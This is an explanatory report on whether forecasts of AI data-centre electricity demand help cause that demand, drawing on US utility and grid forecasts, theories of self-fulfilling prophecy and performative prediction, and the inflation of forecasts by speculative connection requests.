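# Do forecasts of AI compute and electricity demand bring about the demand they predict?

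## The forecasts and what is built from them

Few electricity customers use as much power as the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence. Utilities, grid operators, government agencies, research firms and AI companies publish forecasts of how much electricity these data centres will need. Utilities cite these forecasts when they ask regulators for permission to build power plants and transmission lines. A data centre cannot open without power, so what utilities build affects how many data centres open, and where. A forecast may therefore help create the demand it predicts. Most of the evidence on this question comes from the United States.

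Suppose a utility forecasts 2 gigawatts of new data centres in its territory by 2031 and builds gas plants to serve them. In 2031 the data centres are there, as forecast. Comparing the forecast with the resulting demand can't show whether the forecast helped cause that demand. The developers might have come anyway, or they might have come because this utility had power to sell. In the second case, without the new plants they would have gone to another state or built nothing.

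*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta announced it in December 2024 at 2 gigawatts. The state regulator approved three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 gigawatts, and up to 1.5 gigawatts of solar, which the utility Entergy Louisiana will dedicate to the site. In 2026 Meta raised the plan to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Meta has signed a contract to cover what Entergy must earn on the plants, so Entergy is building for a customer rather than for a forecast. The enlarged campus would also need more power than those plants can deliver, so the expansion is not clear evidence that new supply created demand. The question is harder to settle when utilities build for customers who have not signed contracts.

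### Power, energy and load factor

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, usually measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW and can supply roughly 750,000 to 1 million homes, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). Energy is power added up over time, and national totals are given in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW site running at full power uses 1 TWh in 1,000 hours. US government statistics are often given in billions of kilowatt-hours, and a billion kilowatt-hours equals 1 TWh.

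Load is the power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, and peak demand is the highest load the grid must serve in a year. Planners size plants and lines for the peak. To calculate a year's energy from the peak, they need the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives a load factor of about 60% for the whole US grid. Data centres run more evenly. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, reported a load factor of 82% for its large data centres in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%.

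For a data centre with a peak load of 1 GW, the conversion goes like this:

- A year has 8,760 hours, so at a load factor of 100% the site uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh.
- At a load factor of 80% it uses 0.8 × 8.76 = 7.0 TWh.

"A 1 GW data centre" often means a site with a 1 GW grid connection, but operators seldom use the whole connection. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put average use at around 50% of connection capacity, because operators keep spare equipment and need room for maintenance. At that level, the site uses about 4.4 TWh a year. A planner who assumed it drew 1 GW continuously would expect about 8.8 TWh, twice as much.

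Some utilities may be making this kind of error. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the new demand in utility forecasts implies a load factor of 96%. Growth in off-peak use by other customers explains part of that. The researchers also suspect that some utilities assume values as high as 100% for large customers, and call such values unrealistic.

### Who forecasts, and for what

A utility forecasts load in its own territory. In many states it puts the result into an integrated resource plan, a filing that sets out expected demand and the plants or purchases the utility proposes to meet it. Grid operators run the network across many utilities. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) projects both peak load and energy 20 years ahead, and PJM uses its forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy at auction. Planning authorities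 also file forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on Form 714. The consultancy Grid Strategies uses these filings as the main source for its national totals, as its *Load Growth Forecast Reports* explain.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, forecasts the whole electricity system one to two years ahead. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Smith and colleagues work, models only data centres, based on the equipment their owners buy. Research firms such as BloombergNEF sell longer forecasts to clients. AI companies publish statements of what they need, which support their requests to governments and suppliers.

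News coverage tends to confuse four things that these bodies produce or sign: forecasts, scenarios, targets and contracts. A forecast is what its maker thinks will happen. A scenario is what would follow from an assumption that its maker does not claim is likely. EIA (2026), for instance, built a high-demand case in which growth in the main data-centre regions was 50% above its baseline forecast. A target is what somebody wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended in a letter to the White House that the country add 100 GW of energy capacity a year, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. A contract binds the parties, as Meta's does in Louisiana. Power plants built because of a contract are ordinary commerce, so the plants that matter most to this report's question are those built because of a forecast alone, or because of a target or scenario that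 somebody has treated as a forecast.

### What data centres use now

US data centres used 76 TWh in 2018, or 1.9% of the country's electricity, and more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8%, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). These are the usual figures, and they come from models rather than meter readings. The US has no complete national inventory of data centres and their electricity use, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, and until recently many utilities did not track data centres as a separate class of customer.

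Berkeley Lab fills the gap by estimating the number of running servers, multiplying by the average power each one draws, and adding storage, networking and cooling. Crosier and colleagues took their numbers from the lab's 2024 edition, whose historical series stopped at 2023, so their figure for 2025 was a projection. According to the Energy Department's (DOE) summary, that edition estimated that use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023. The newer edition by Smith and colleagues estimates 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US consumption. It also slightly lowers the estimates for earlier years, mainly because analysts now think fewer AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and because the lab changed its assumptions about how much power AI servers draw.

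Forecasters disagree even about how much electricity data centres use now. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* cites a BloombergNEF estimate of 5.9% of US electricity consumption as of mid-2026. Growth since 2025 may explain some of the difference from 4.8%, but one percentage point of US consumption is more than 40 TWh a year, about what six 1 GW data centres use at an 80% load factor.

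### How the national projections moved

In 2022, utilities and grid operators together forecast that US summer peak demand would grow by 24 GW over five years. Wilson and colleagues added up each year's filings and found that the five-year forecast rose to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure. The rest, which comes from industry, oil and gas, and other sources, is still well above the 2022 total.

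Wilson and colleagues think the 90 GW is about 25 GW too high. They compared it with the investment bank TD Cowen's projection from chip shipments, which gave 65 GW by 2030, and with a database of actual projects, which listed about 60 GW due to open before 2029. Utilities base their forecasts on customers' requests for connections, some of which are speculative, and few allow for equipment shortages. But the benchmarks are dated, since TD Cowen's is from mid-2024 and other forecasters have raised their numbers a good deal since then.

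BloombergNEF has made the most visible revisions, raising its forecast of US data-centre capacity in 2035 from roughly 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026. The 78 GW figure comes from the arithmetic in Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Axios noted in December that even 106 GW was conservative compared with the estimates of Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey.

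BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) explains that the July 2026 edition's figures of 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035 are its base case, which is what the firm thinks developers will build. A third figure that circulates with them, 207 GW in 2033, comes from a separate scenario, so the three together do not show capacity falling between 2033 and 2035. That scenario starts from expected AI chip sales and leaves out every other constraint, and BloombergNEF offers it as an upper bound. It exceeds the base case by 42 GW in 2030, Utility Dive reports, and by 63 GW in 2033.

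BloombergNEF describes the 207 GW as capacity added between 2023 and 2033, whereas the base-case figures are totals. Subtracting 63 GW from 207 GW leaves 144 GW, which is low for a 2033 total because a straight line from 118 to 194 GW gives about 164 GW for that year. The most likely explanation is that the 144 GW excludes about 20 GW that already existed when the count began.

The forecast rose mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December, which is evidence of what they intend to build. Of the 100 largest projects, 52, totalling 87 GW, come from companies that have never built a data centre. Inside Climate News took the new forecast as a sign that the numbers no longer made sense, citing unproven business models, local opposition and the slow growth of the grid. But by the end of 2025 the country had 47 GW of data-centre capacity, according to Utility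 Dive, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast, and the largest miss was in Texas. This supports the early years of the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about 2035, when most of the capacity would come from projects that are now at an early stage.

| Forecaster | What the figure counts | Earlier editions | Later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Growth in US peak demand over five years, all customers | 24 GW (2022), 38 GW (2023), 64 GW (2024) | 166 GW (2025) |
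| BloombergNEF | US data-centre capacity in 2035 | 78 GW (April 2025), 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) |
| Smith and colleagues | US data-centre electricity use in 2028 | 325–580 TWh (December 2024) | 464 TWh (June 2026) |
| EIA | Total US electricity use in 2027 | 4,399 TWh (July 2026) | 4,349 TWh (September 2026) |

Berkeley Lab's projection has been much steadier, and its new figure for 2028 falls in the middle of the old range. For 2030, Smith and colleagues give a reference case of 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Dividing 649 TWh by 8,760 hours gives an average load of 74 GW, which requires 148 GW of grid connections if half their capacity is used on average. That is compatible with BloombergNEF's 118 GW for the same year, because a grid connection is usually larger than the equipment behind it. Forecasts of installed capacity in 2030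 still differ by about 100 GW from lowest to highest, roughly the capacity of the US nuclear fleet.

The September edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that electricity sales will rise by almost 2% in both 2026 and 2027, whereas the utility filings that Wilson and colleagues added up imply growth of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. If EIA is right about the first two years, growth in the other three would have to average a little over 8% a year to reach the utilities' total. US electricity use last grew at such rates in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth could be concentrated in those later years, since many large campuses are still under construction.

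EIA also revises its forecasts, both up and down. In January, EIA (2026) expected electricity use to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. In July it forecast demand of 4,399 TWh for 2027, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). By September it had lowered that to 4,349 TWh, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Texas had stopped connecting new data centres while it audited proposed projects, and within a month EIA cut its 2027 sales forecast for the region that includes Texas by 4.7%. In November, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that power-sector generation would grow by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027.

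### Why building starts on a forecast

Utilities need long forecasts because power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres. Xie and colleagues say that a large data centre can appear on the grid within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission take three to seven years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives about four years for a large gas plant, more than ten for the average overhead transmission line and nearly twenty for the most recent expansion of a nuclear plant. Gas plants may now take longer than four years, since Crosier and colleagues report waits of five to seven years for the turbines alone.

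BloombergNEF's figures for developing a data centre are longer than the 12 to 24 months because they include preparation before construction. The largest cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a site, 3 of them in preparation, and other developers take 8.4 years, 5.7 of them in preparation. That leaves between two and three years of building. A developer can still walk away fairly cheaply during the preparation, but a utility that has ordered turbines can't.

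If a data centre is due to open in January 2031 and takes two years to build, its developer can wait until January 2029 to start construction. A gas plant to serve it has to be started by January 2027, using the four-year figure. If the turbines alone take five to seven years, the utility should have ordered them between 2024 and the beginning of 2026. A transmission line that takes ten years would have had to be started by January 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For most of this time, the utility is relying on an estimate of demand, with no finished building and often no signed customer.

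A utility that underestimates demand risks blackouts, while one that overestimates it may leave customers paying for plants that nobody needs. Utilities and developers are now guarding mainly against a shortage. Orders for gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global, whose analysts attribute the surge to data centres.

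## When a forecast causes the outcome it predicts

A utility may order turbines because of a forecast and later find that the forecast was right. Sociologists and economists have long studied one way this can happen, in which people act on a prediction and their actions make it come true. Their work offers a test for distinguishing such cases from ordinary good forecasting.

### Merton's bank and Biggs's test

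The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent and well run, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so when enough of them believe the rumour and try to withdraw their savings, the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false belief true. By contrast, predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit.

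Merton noted that whoever started the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. He also named the opposite case, in which a prediction fails because people react to it, a "suicidal prophecy", now also known as a self-defeating forecast.

Merton's definition does not fit forecasts of electricity demand well, because it requires a belief that is false at the start, as the rumour about the bank was. A forecast of demand in 2031 is neither true nor false in that sense, since the demand depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) instead refers to beliefs that are false or arbitrary. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality.

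Biggs sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. First, someone must hold a belief and make it true by acting on it. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted gives that pupil harder work and more encouragement, and the pupil does well as a result. Second, at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs adds the second condition to exclude conventions, such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know that they keep left because other drivers do.

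The misunderstanding matters less for power plants. A utility's managers may know that spare power attracts data centres, and the plants cost the same whether or not they know it. For electricity planning, then, a forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true only because people acted on it.

Biggs tests the difficult last part of that definition by asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. If the pupil would have done badly had the teacher thought them mediocre, the belief made the difference. If the pupil would have done well anyway, the teacher had only judged them correctly. The teacher's expectation comes true in both cases, so a correct forecast is not necessarily self-fulfilling.

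Bank runs show how easily a correct forecast can be mistaken for a self-fulfilling one. Merton's mechanism is real, but it seems to have been uncommon in bank runs, its most famous setting. Biggs reviews studies by economic historians of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his parable. The banks that failed were already in worse financial shape than the ones that survived. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended and later reopened looked no different from banks that had never suspended. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Large depositors knew more about these banks' finances and kept their money in. Most of the depositors who ran on a bank that then failed were probably right that it was unsound.

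Biggs also asks why people act on a belief before they have good evidence for it. One reason is that one mistake can do much more harm than the opposite mistake. A depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses almost nothing, while one who stays with a failing bank may lose everything. Utilities that fear blackouts more than spare plants are in a similar position. Another reason is that somebody gains by spreading the belief. Both reasons help explain why a doubtful forecast might still lead to construction, but not why there would then be customers.

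### Can a published forecast be right at all?

In 1928, twenty years before Merton's article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts are self-defeating. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his thesis, any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome it predicted. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid forecasts.

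The usual example concerns wheat. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes it from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Buck. An economist expects a glut and predicts a low price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, so there is no glut and the price may even rise.

But the economist could have allowed for the growers' reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon made it the same year about elections, where a published prediction can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. As an invented example, suppose a bushel of wheat sells for 9 dollars minus half the forecast price. If the economist forecasts 4 dollars, growers plant so little that the price is 7 dollars, and if the forecast is 8 dollars, they plant so much that the price is 5 dollars. A forecast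 of 6 dollars leads to a price of 6 dollars, so it is correct even though every grower has reacted to it.

A forecast that matches the outcome it leads to exists whenever the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. If both are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(F) is the outcome that follows a forecast F, the forecaster needs an F for which R(F) = F, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The outcome cannot be lower than the forecast at F = 0 or higher than it at F = 1, so the difference R(F) − F is zero or above at F = 0 and zero or below at F = 1. Because R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero at some F from 0 to 1.

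Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about jumps. Harel collects several of their examples. Ten voters choosing between two candidates can produce only 11 results, and shoppers may react sharply when a price goes from $39.99 to $40. People can also respond to a forecast by inventing something nobody foresaw, in which case the forecaster cannot know R in advance. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

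Outcomes in electricity planning can jump too, because a utility builds a whole turbine or none, and a state can stop connecting data centres altogether, as Texas did during its audit. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, there is still a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true, however large the jumps. But a sudden fall in the outcome can leave no fixed point. Suppose load reaches 110 GW after any forecast of up to 100 GW, but after any higher forecast regulators pause connections and load stops at 80 GW.

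Harel points out that self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for forecasters, since they only make a forecast more likely to be right. These reactions are a problem for regulators and customers, who have to judge whether a forecast that came true was a good one.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists took up the subject in 2020, because software predictions now affect the people they are about. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there, and the traffic builds up. Researchers call the theory of such cases performative prediction.

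In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use. Write θ for a model's settings, P(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model, and Risk(θ, P) for the model's average error on data P. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ ∈ arg min over θ of Risk(θ, P(θₛ)).

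Once people have reacted to the model, no other available model fits the resulting data better, so a forecaster who refits the model to that data has no reason to change it.

A model can be stable even if another model would have had a lower error had people acted on that one instead. To find out, the forecaster would have to compare models by Risk(θ, P(θ)), the error of each model on the data that its own use produces. The model with the lowest such error is performatively optimal, and it may not be stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data produced by using a stable model never give the forecaster a reason to change it.

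Planners who update a load forecast every year from the latest figures are roughly doing what the theory calls retraining. Retraining settles on a single stable model if people react mildly enough to each new model. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the error. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, three rounds cut the distance to an eighth or less. If people react more strongly than the condition allows, yearly updates may never settle on a stable forecast.

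Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish learning from steering. A forecaster learns by fitting a model to existing conditions, and steers by pushing conditions towards ones the model predicts well. A utility that forecasts 2 GW of new data centres and then offers discounts until it has signed up 2 GW is steering. Its forecasting error will be as low as that of a utility that understood its market.

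Grunberg and Modigliani had shown only that a correct forecast exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can find accurate predictions efficiently, however people react to them. Accurate here means calibrated, so that about 30% of the projects given a 30% chance of opening do open. The proof holds even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, and requires only that outcomes stay within a bounded range. The method makes many predictions in turn, corrects for past errors, and then picks at random among the prediction rules it used.

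A forecaster can get around the jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. If regulators pause connections once the forecast passes 100 GW, the forecaster could publish 100 GW two-thirds of the time and slightly more the rest of the time. The load would be 110 GW in the first case and 80 GW in the second, which averages 100 GW. The forecasts would be right on average, although each one would be wrong. This is useful to a website that makes millions of predictions, but much less useful to a utility that has one chance to forecast 2035.

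Perdomo's other finding, which is more relevant to utilities, is that predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a respected analyst gives every project a 50% chance of opening, so lenders hesitate and finance half of them at random. The forecast is calibrated but useless for telling which projects will open. If the analyst had given every project a 100% chance, lenders would have financed them all, and the forecast would have been right every time. The analyst's record covers only what happened after forecasts of 50%, so someone who examined it might reasonably conclude that the analyst had no influence on the outcomes.

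### Models that change markets

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a loop of this kind in finance. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. Economists had a formula for what options should cost, the Black–Scholes model, before options had an organised market. As Biggs retells the story, traders in the new market used the formula, helped by data sheets that one of its creators sold, and prices came to match it closely. In the crash of 1987, the traders discovered that the formula underestimated how much share prices can move.

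MacKenzie distinguishes cases where traders use a model without changing the market from cases where their use of it changes the market. In the strongest case, using the model makes the market more like the model's description of it. MacKenzie calls this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. In counterperformativity, using the model makes the market less like that description.

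Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes these definitions and objects to the vocabulary. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances such as "I promise", where saying the words is the act. Publishing a theory of option prices, by contrast, affects prices only if people learn the theory, believe it and trade on it, which is an ordinary chain of causes. Electricity forecasts can likewise affect load only through decisions by planners, regulators, lenders and developers, and researchers can examine those decisions one at a time.

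MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, call a model counterperformative only when using it creates the conditions that contradict it. A load forecast would be counterperformative if utilities built new plants because of it, electricity prices rose to pay for those plants, and the higher prices drove developers away. If a recession cut demand for AI instead, the forecast would also turn out too high, but its use would not have caused the error.

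### A small illustrative model

A few lines of algebra bring these ideas together. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are round figures rather than estimates. A forecast F leads utilities to build capacity K:

K = aF

The demand that customers would like to connect is

D = D₀ + bK − cF

Actual load L is the smaller of the two, because customers cannot draw power that the grid cannot deliver, and will not draw power that they do not want:

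L = min(D, K)

D₀ is the demand that would exist regardless of what anyone forecast or built. The investment effect, a, is how much capacity utilities build for each extra gigawatt in the forecast. The capacity effect, b, is how much extra demand each gigawatt of capacity creates, much as a widened road can draw extra traffic. The counter-effect, c, is how much each forecast gigawatt reduces demand through the prices, rules or opposition it leads to.

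With D₀ = 100 GW, a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 0, four forecasts give these results:

| Forecast (GW) | Capacity (GW) | Wanted demand (GW) | Actual load (GW) | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 114 | 70 | 44 GW of demand without power |
| 120 | 120 | 124 | 120 | 4 GW of demand without power |
| 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | nothing |
| 150 | 150 | 130 | 130 | 20 GW of idle capacity |

A forecast comes true as long as customers want at least as much power as utilities have built. Here, a forecast of F GW leads utilities to build F GW and customers to want 100 + 0.2F GW, so every forecast up to 125 GW comes true. Forecasts of 70 GW and 120 GW would both be exactly right. Each of these forecasts is a fixed point in Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

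The counter-effect lowers the limit. When a = 1, the highest forecast that comes true is D₀ / (1 − b + c). With c = 0.1, it is 100 / 0.9, or about 111 GW. A forecast of 120 GW then produces only 112 GW of load and leaves 8 GW idle. If c is larger than b, the limit drops below 100 GW. With c = 0.3, a forecast of 100 GW matches the demand that would have existed without it, but people's reactions to the forecast reduce load to 90 GW.

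Low forecasts also fulfil themselves. A forecast of 70 GW comes true because utilities build too little, leaving 44 GW of would-be demand without power, and it would come true even if new capacity created no demand. Forecasts above 100 GW depend on the demand that new capacity creates, without which a forecast of 120 GW would leave 20 GW idle. The highest forecast that can fulfil itself depends on b, the gigawatts of demand created by each new gigawatt of capacity. With no counter-effect, the limit is 200 GW at b = 0.5, and there is no limit at b = 1. It seems unlikely that b reaches 1 across a country, though a single utility might come closer by drawing projects away from its neighbours.

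A wide range of forecasts can come exactly true only if a is exactly 1. If utilities build 0.9 GW for each gigawatt forecast, load always falls short of the forecast, and a forecast of 120 GW produces 108 GW. If they build 1.1 GW, perhaps to keep a reserve, a forecast of 70 GW produces 77 GW, and the only positive forecast that comes exactly true is about 128 GW. In both cases, load still follows the forecast over much of the range, which matters more than an exact match. The model also assumes that nobody builds without a forecast. In practice, a developer could install its own generators, or a utility could catch up a few years late, and either would weaken the link between a low forecast and a low load.

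Now suppose that the forecast was 120 GW, utilities built 120 GW, and load reached 120 GW. At least three different situations fit those facts, all with a = 1 and c = 0:

| Situation | D₀ (GW) | b | Wanted demand (GW) | Load after a forecast of 120 GW | Load after a forecast of 150 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity drew in extra demand | 100 | 0.2 | 124 | 120 | 130 |
| The forecast matched demand that already existed | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
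| A shortage of capacity held demand back | 160 | 0 | 160 | 120 | 150 |

Nobody could tell from the actual load which of the three cases had occurred. A lower forecast of 100 GW would not have helped either, because the load would have been 100 GW in all three. The number of customers still waiting for power would help distinguish them if developers' requests were reliable, but some requests are speculative. The cases would differ most clearly under a higher forecast, but nobody made one in this example.

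### What the evidence has to show

To show that a forecast of AI demand fulfilled itself, researchers need evidence that a utility built more because its forecast was higher. Contracted plants, such as Entergy's for Meta, do not count, and neither do plants the utility needed anyway to replace old ones.

Showing that a forecast caused the demand it predicted also requires evidence that data centres opened because power was available. Spare capacity can raise demand for one utility without raising it nationally. If a company builds a data centre in Ohio instead of Virginia because Ohio has spare power, the data centre adds to the Ohio utility's demand but not to the national total.

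Finally, they have to estimate what would have happened under a different forecast. In some fields, researchers can find out by experiment. Biggs describes studies in which psychologists picked pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils showed unusual promise. In the most favourable conditions, the pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than their classmates on IQ tests. Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings on a music website, so that users believed the least popular songs were the most popular. These false beliefs changed the outcome but did not completely determine it. The worst songs gained listeners and the best ones lost them, but the very best songs gradually climbed back.

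Regulators do not assign load forecasts at random, so there is no randomized experiment to show whether forecasts raise demand. The nearest substitute would be a statistical study comparing utilities that had similar customers and similar requests for connections but published different forecasts. Researchers have done similar studies in schools, testing whether teachers' expectations predict students' later marks after allowing for earlier ones.

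Harel would avoid counterfactuals because nobody can observe them. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) make the same point about software in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, arguing that once an organisation uses a model, it can no longer see what would have happened without one. Harel proposes a before-and-after test. A theory is self-fulfilling if its predictions were false before people believed them and became true afterwards because of how people reacted. This test is easier to apply, but it would be weak evidence about AI because utilities raised their forecasts in the same years in which ChatGPT appeared and chip sales boomed. Load could have risen afterwards for either reason. Separating the two requires estimating what demand would have been without the higher forecasts, which is the kind of counterfactual Harel would avoid.

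Researchers can still estimate each link separately and use the estimates to work out the counterfactual. In the small model, each extra gigawatt in the forecast changes wanted demand by ab − c gigawatts. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, raising the forecast by 10 GW adds 1 GW of wanted demand, and utilities build 10 GW to serve it.

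## How proposed data centres enter electricity forecasts

Forecasts of data-centre load come largely from lists of proposed projects. Some of these projects will never open, others will open late or use less power than their developers asked for, and some appear on several utilities' lists. A forecaster who counts every project on such a list in full will predict too much demand. A utility that builds enough plants to meet that forecast will have some sitting idle unless the new capacity attracts other customers.

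### From a first enquiry to a regional forecast

Suppose a developer wants to open a 300 MW data centre in 2029 but has not chosen a site, so it asks utilities in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania for a connection. Asking is easy. In Texas, for example, companies have only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to The Texas Tribune.

Each utility works out what new substations would cost and when it could supply the site. The developer waits for these estimates before deciding whether to sign an electricity service agreement, the contract that commits a customer to pay. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains that utilities put many projects into their forecasts before the developer makes this decision, because plants and lines take so long to build. Utilities increasingly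 multiply early requests by a probability, but they have only a few years of experience to base it on.

Those probabilities can correct for duplicates only if each utility allows for the chance that the project will be built in another utility's territory. If all three utilities give the 300 MW data centre a one-in-three chance, each adds 100 MW to its forecast. The total of 300 MW is right for the country, although each forecast is wrong for the utility's own territory. If each utility gives the project a 60% chance, the total is 540 MW, and if each counts it in full, the total is 900 MW.

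The utility then reports the project to its grid operator, which adds it to a forecast of ordinary growth from sources such as the economy and electric vehicles. National totals are the sum of the regional figures, and the published peak doesn't show how many separate buildings it includes. A project can also be counted more than once when no developer has filed twice. An executive at the pipeline company Williams, quoted by London Economics, said that projects get counted two or three times because different companies are developing pieces of the same one.

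Size is a second source of error. Developers ask for the most power they might need, and data centres in Texas have drawn about half of what their developers requested. Planners may also overestimate the load factor, which is average demand as a share of peak demand, by assuming a figure close to the 96% implied by utility forecasts instead of the usual 80% or so. The two errors multiply. A site forecast to peak at 300 MW with a load factor of 96% would use 2.5 TWh a year. If it instead peaks at 150 MW with a load factor of 80%, it will use 1.05 TWh, or 42% as much. An inflated load factor does not raise the forecast peak, but it can make a plant designed to run all year look like a better purchase than one designed to run only when demand is highest.

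Opening dates also slip. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, which found that builders had not started on more than 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027. Since construction alone usually takes about two years, most of that capacity will probably open late. Late projects still add load eventually, so delays matter most for forecasts of the next few years.

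### Why developers file more requests than they need

A developer can apply to three utilities at once and compare their prices and connection dates before choosing. Applying to them one at a time could delay the project by years.

Requesting a connection is like buying an option. Suppose an early connection is worth $20 million to a developer and each extra request costs $100,000. Another request pays for itself if it raises the chance of an early connection by more than half a percentage point. If the developer comes to expect a worse power shortage and values an early connection at $40 million, the threshold falls to a quarter of a point. London Economics quotes a former Texas utility commissioner who made the same argument, that developers will keep buying places in the queue as long as a place costs less than the chance of using it is worth.

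The number of surplus requests is harder to estimate. A former Google engineering director said there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction, and the president of a shale gas company expected developers to build only 10% of announced projects. London Economics reports both figures, which are informed guesses. The first ratio would be high even if every developer intended to build, because most of the projects that developers do intend to build have not started construction.

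### Do forecasts of shortage inflate the next forecast?

If expected scarcity makes a place in the queue more valuable, a high forecast could lead to more requests, which could raise the next forecast. If each extra gigawatt in this year's forecast leads to r gigawatts of extra requests, and planners count a share s of those requests next year, then one extra gigawatt adds rs gigawatts to the next forecast and (rs)² to the one after. As long as rs is below 1, the total increase, including the original gigawatt, approaches 1/(1 − rs) gigawatts.

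If r is 0.5, an initial error of 10 GW grows to 20 GW when planners count every request in full, but to only 11.6 GW when they count 28% of each request. Discounting requests therefore weakens the feedback, even if developers keep filing as many as before.

Events in Texas fit this account. In February 2025 the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), published a forecast that supply would fall 6.2% short of demand in the tightest hour of summer 2026. The demand figure included projects without contracts. Developers filed 225 new large-load requests that year, in a system built for a queue of 40 to 50, and the following April ERCOT's preliminary forecast was far higher. But AI companies were also raising their spending quickly in 2025, and developers might have filed just as many requests if ERCOT had forecast a surplus. The same doubt applies to the national five-year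 forecasts that Grid Strategies compiled, which rose in every edition from 2022 to 2025.

Forecasts of shortage can also send developers elsewhere. In *LAS Meeting*, a draft study for PJM by the consultancy Charles River Associates, Stover and Patria (2026) expect PJM's shortage of generation to push some new data centres to use their own generators and others to move to the neighbouring grids MISO and SPP. Developers who apply to those grids would raise the combined forecast if they kept their requests in PJM, but would only move demand from one region to another if they withdrew them.

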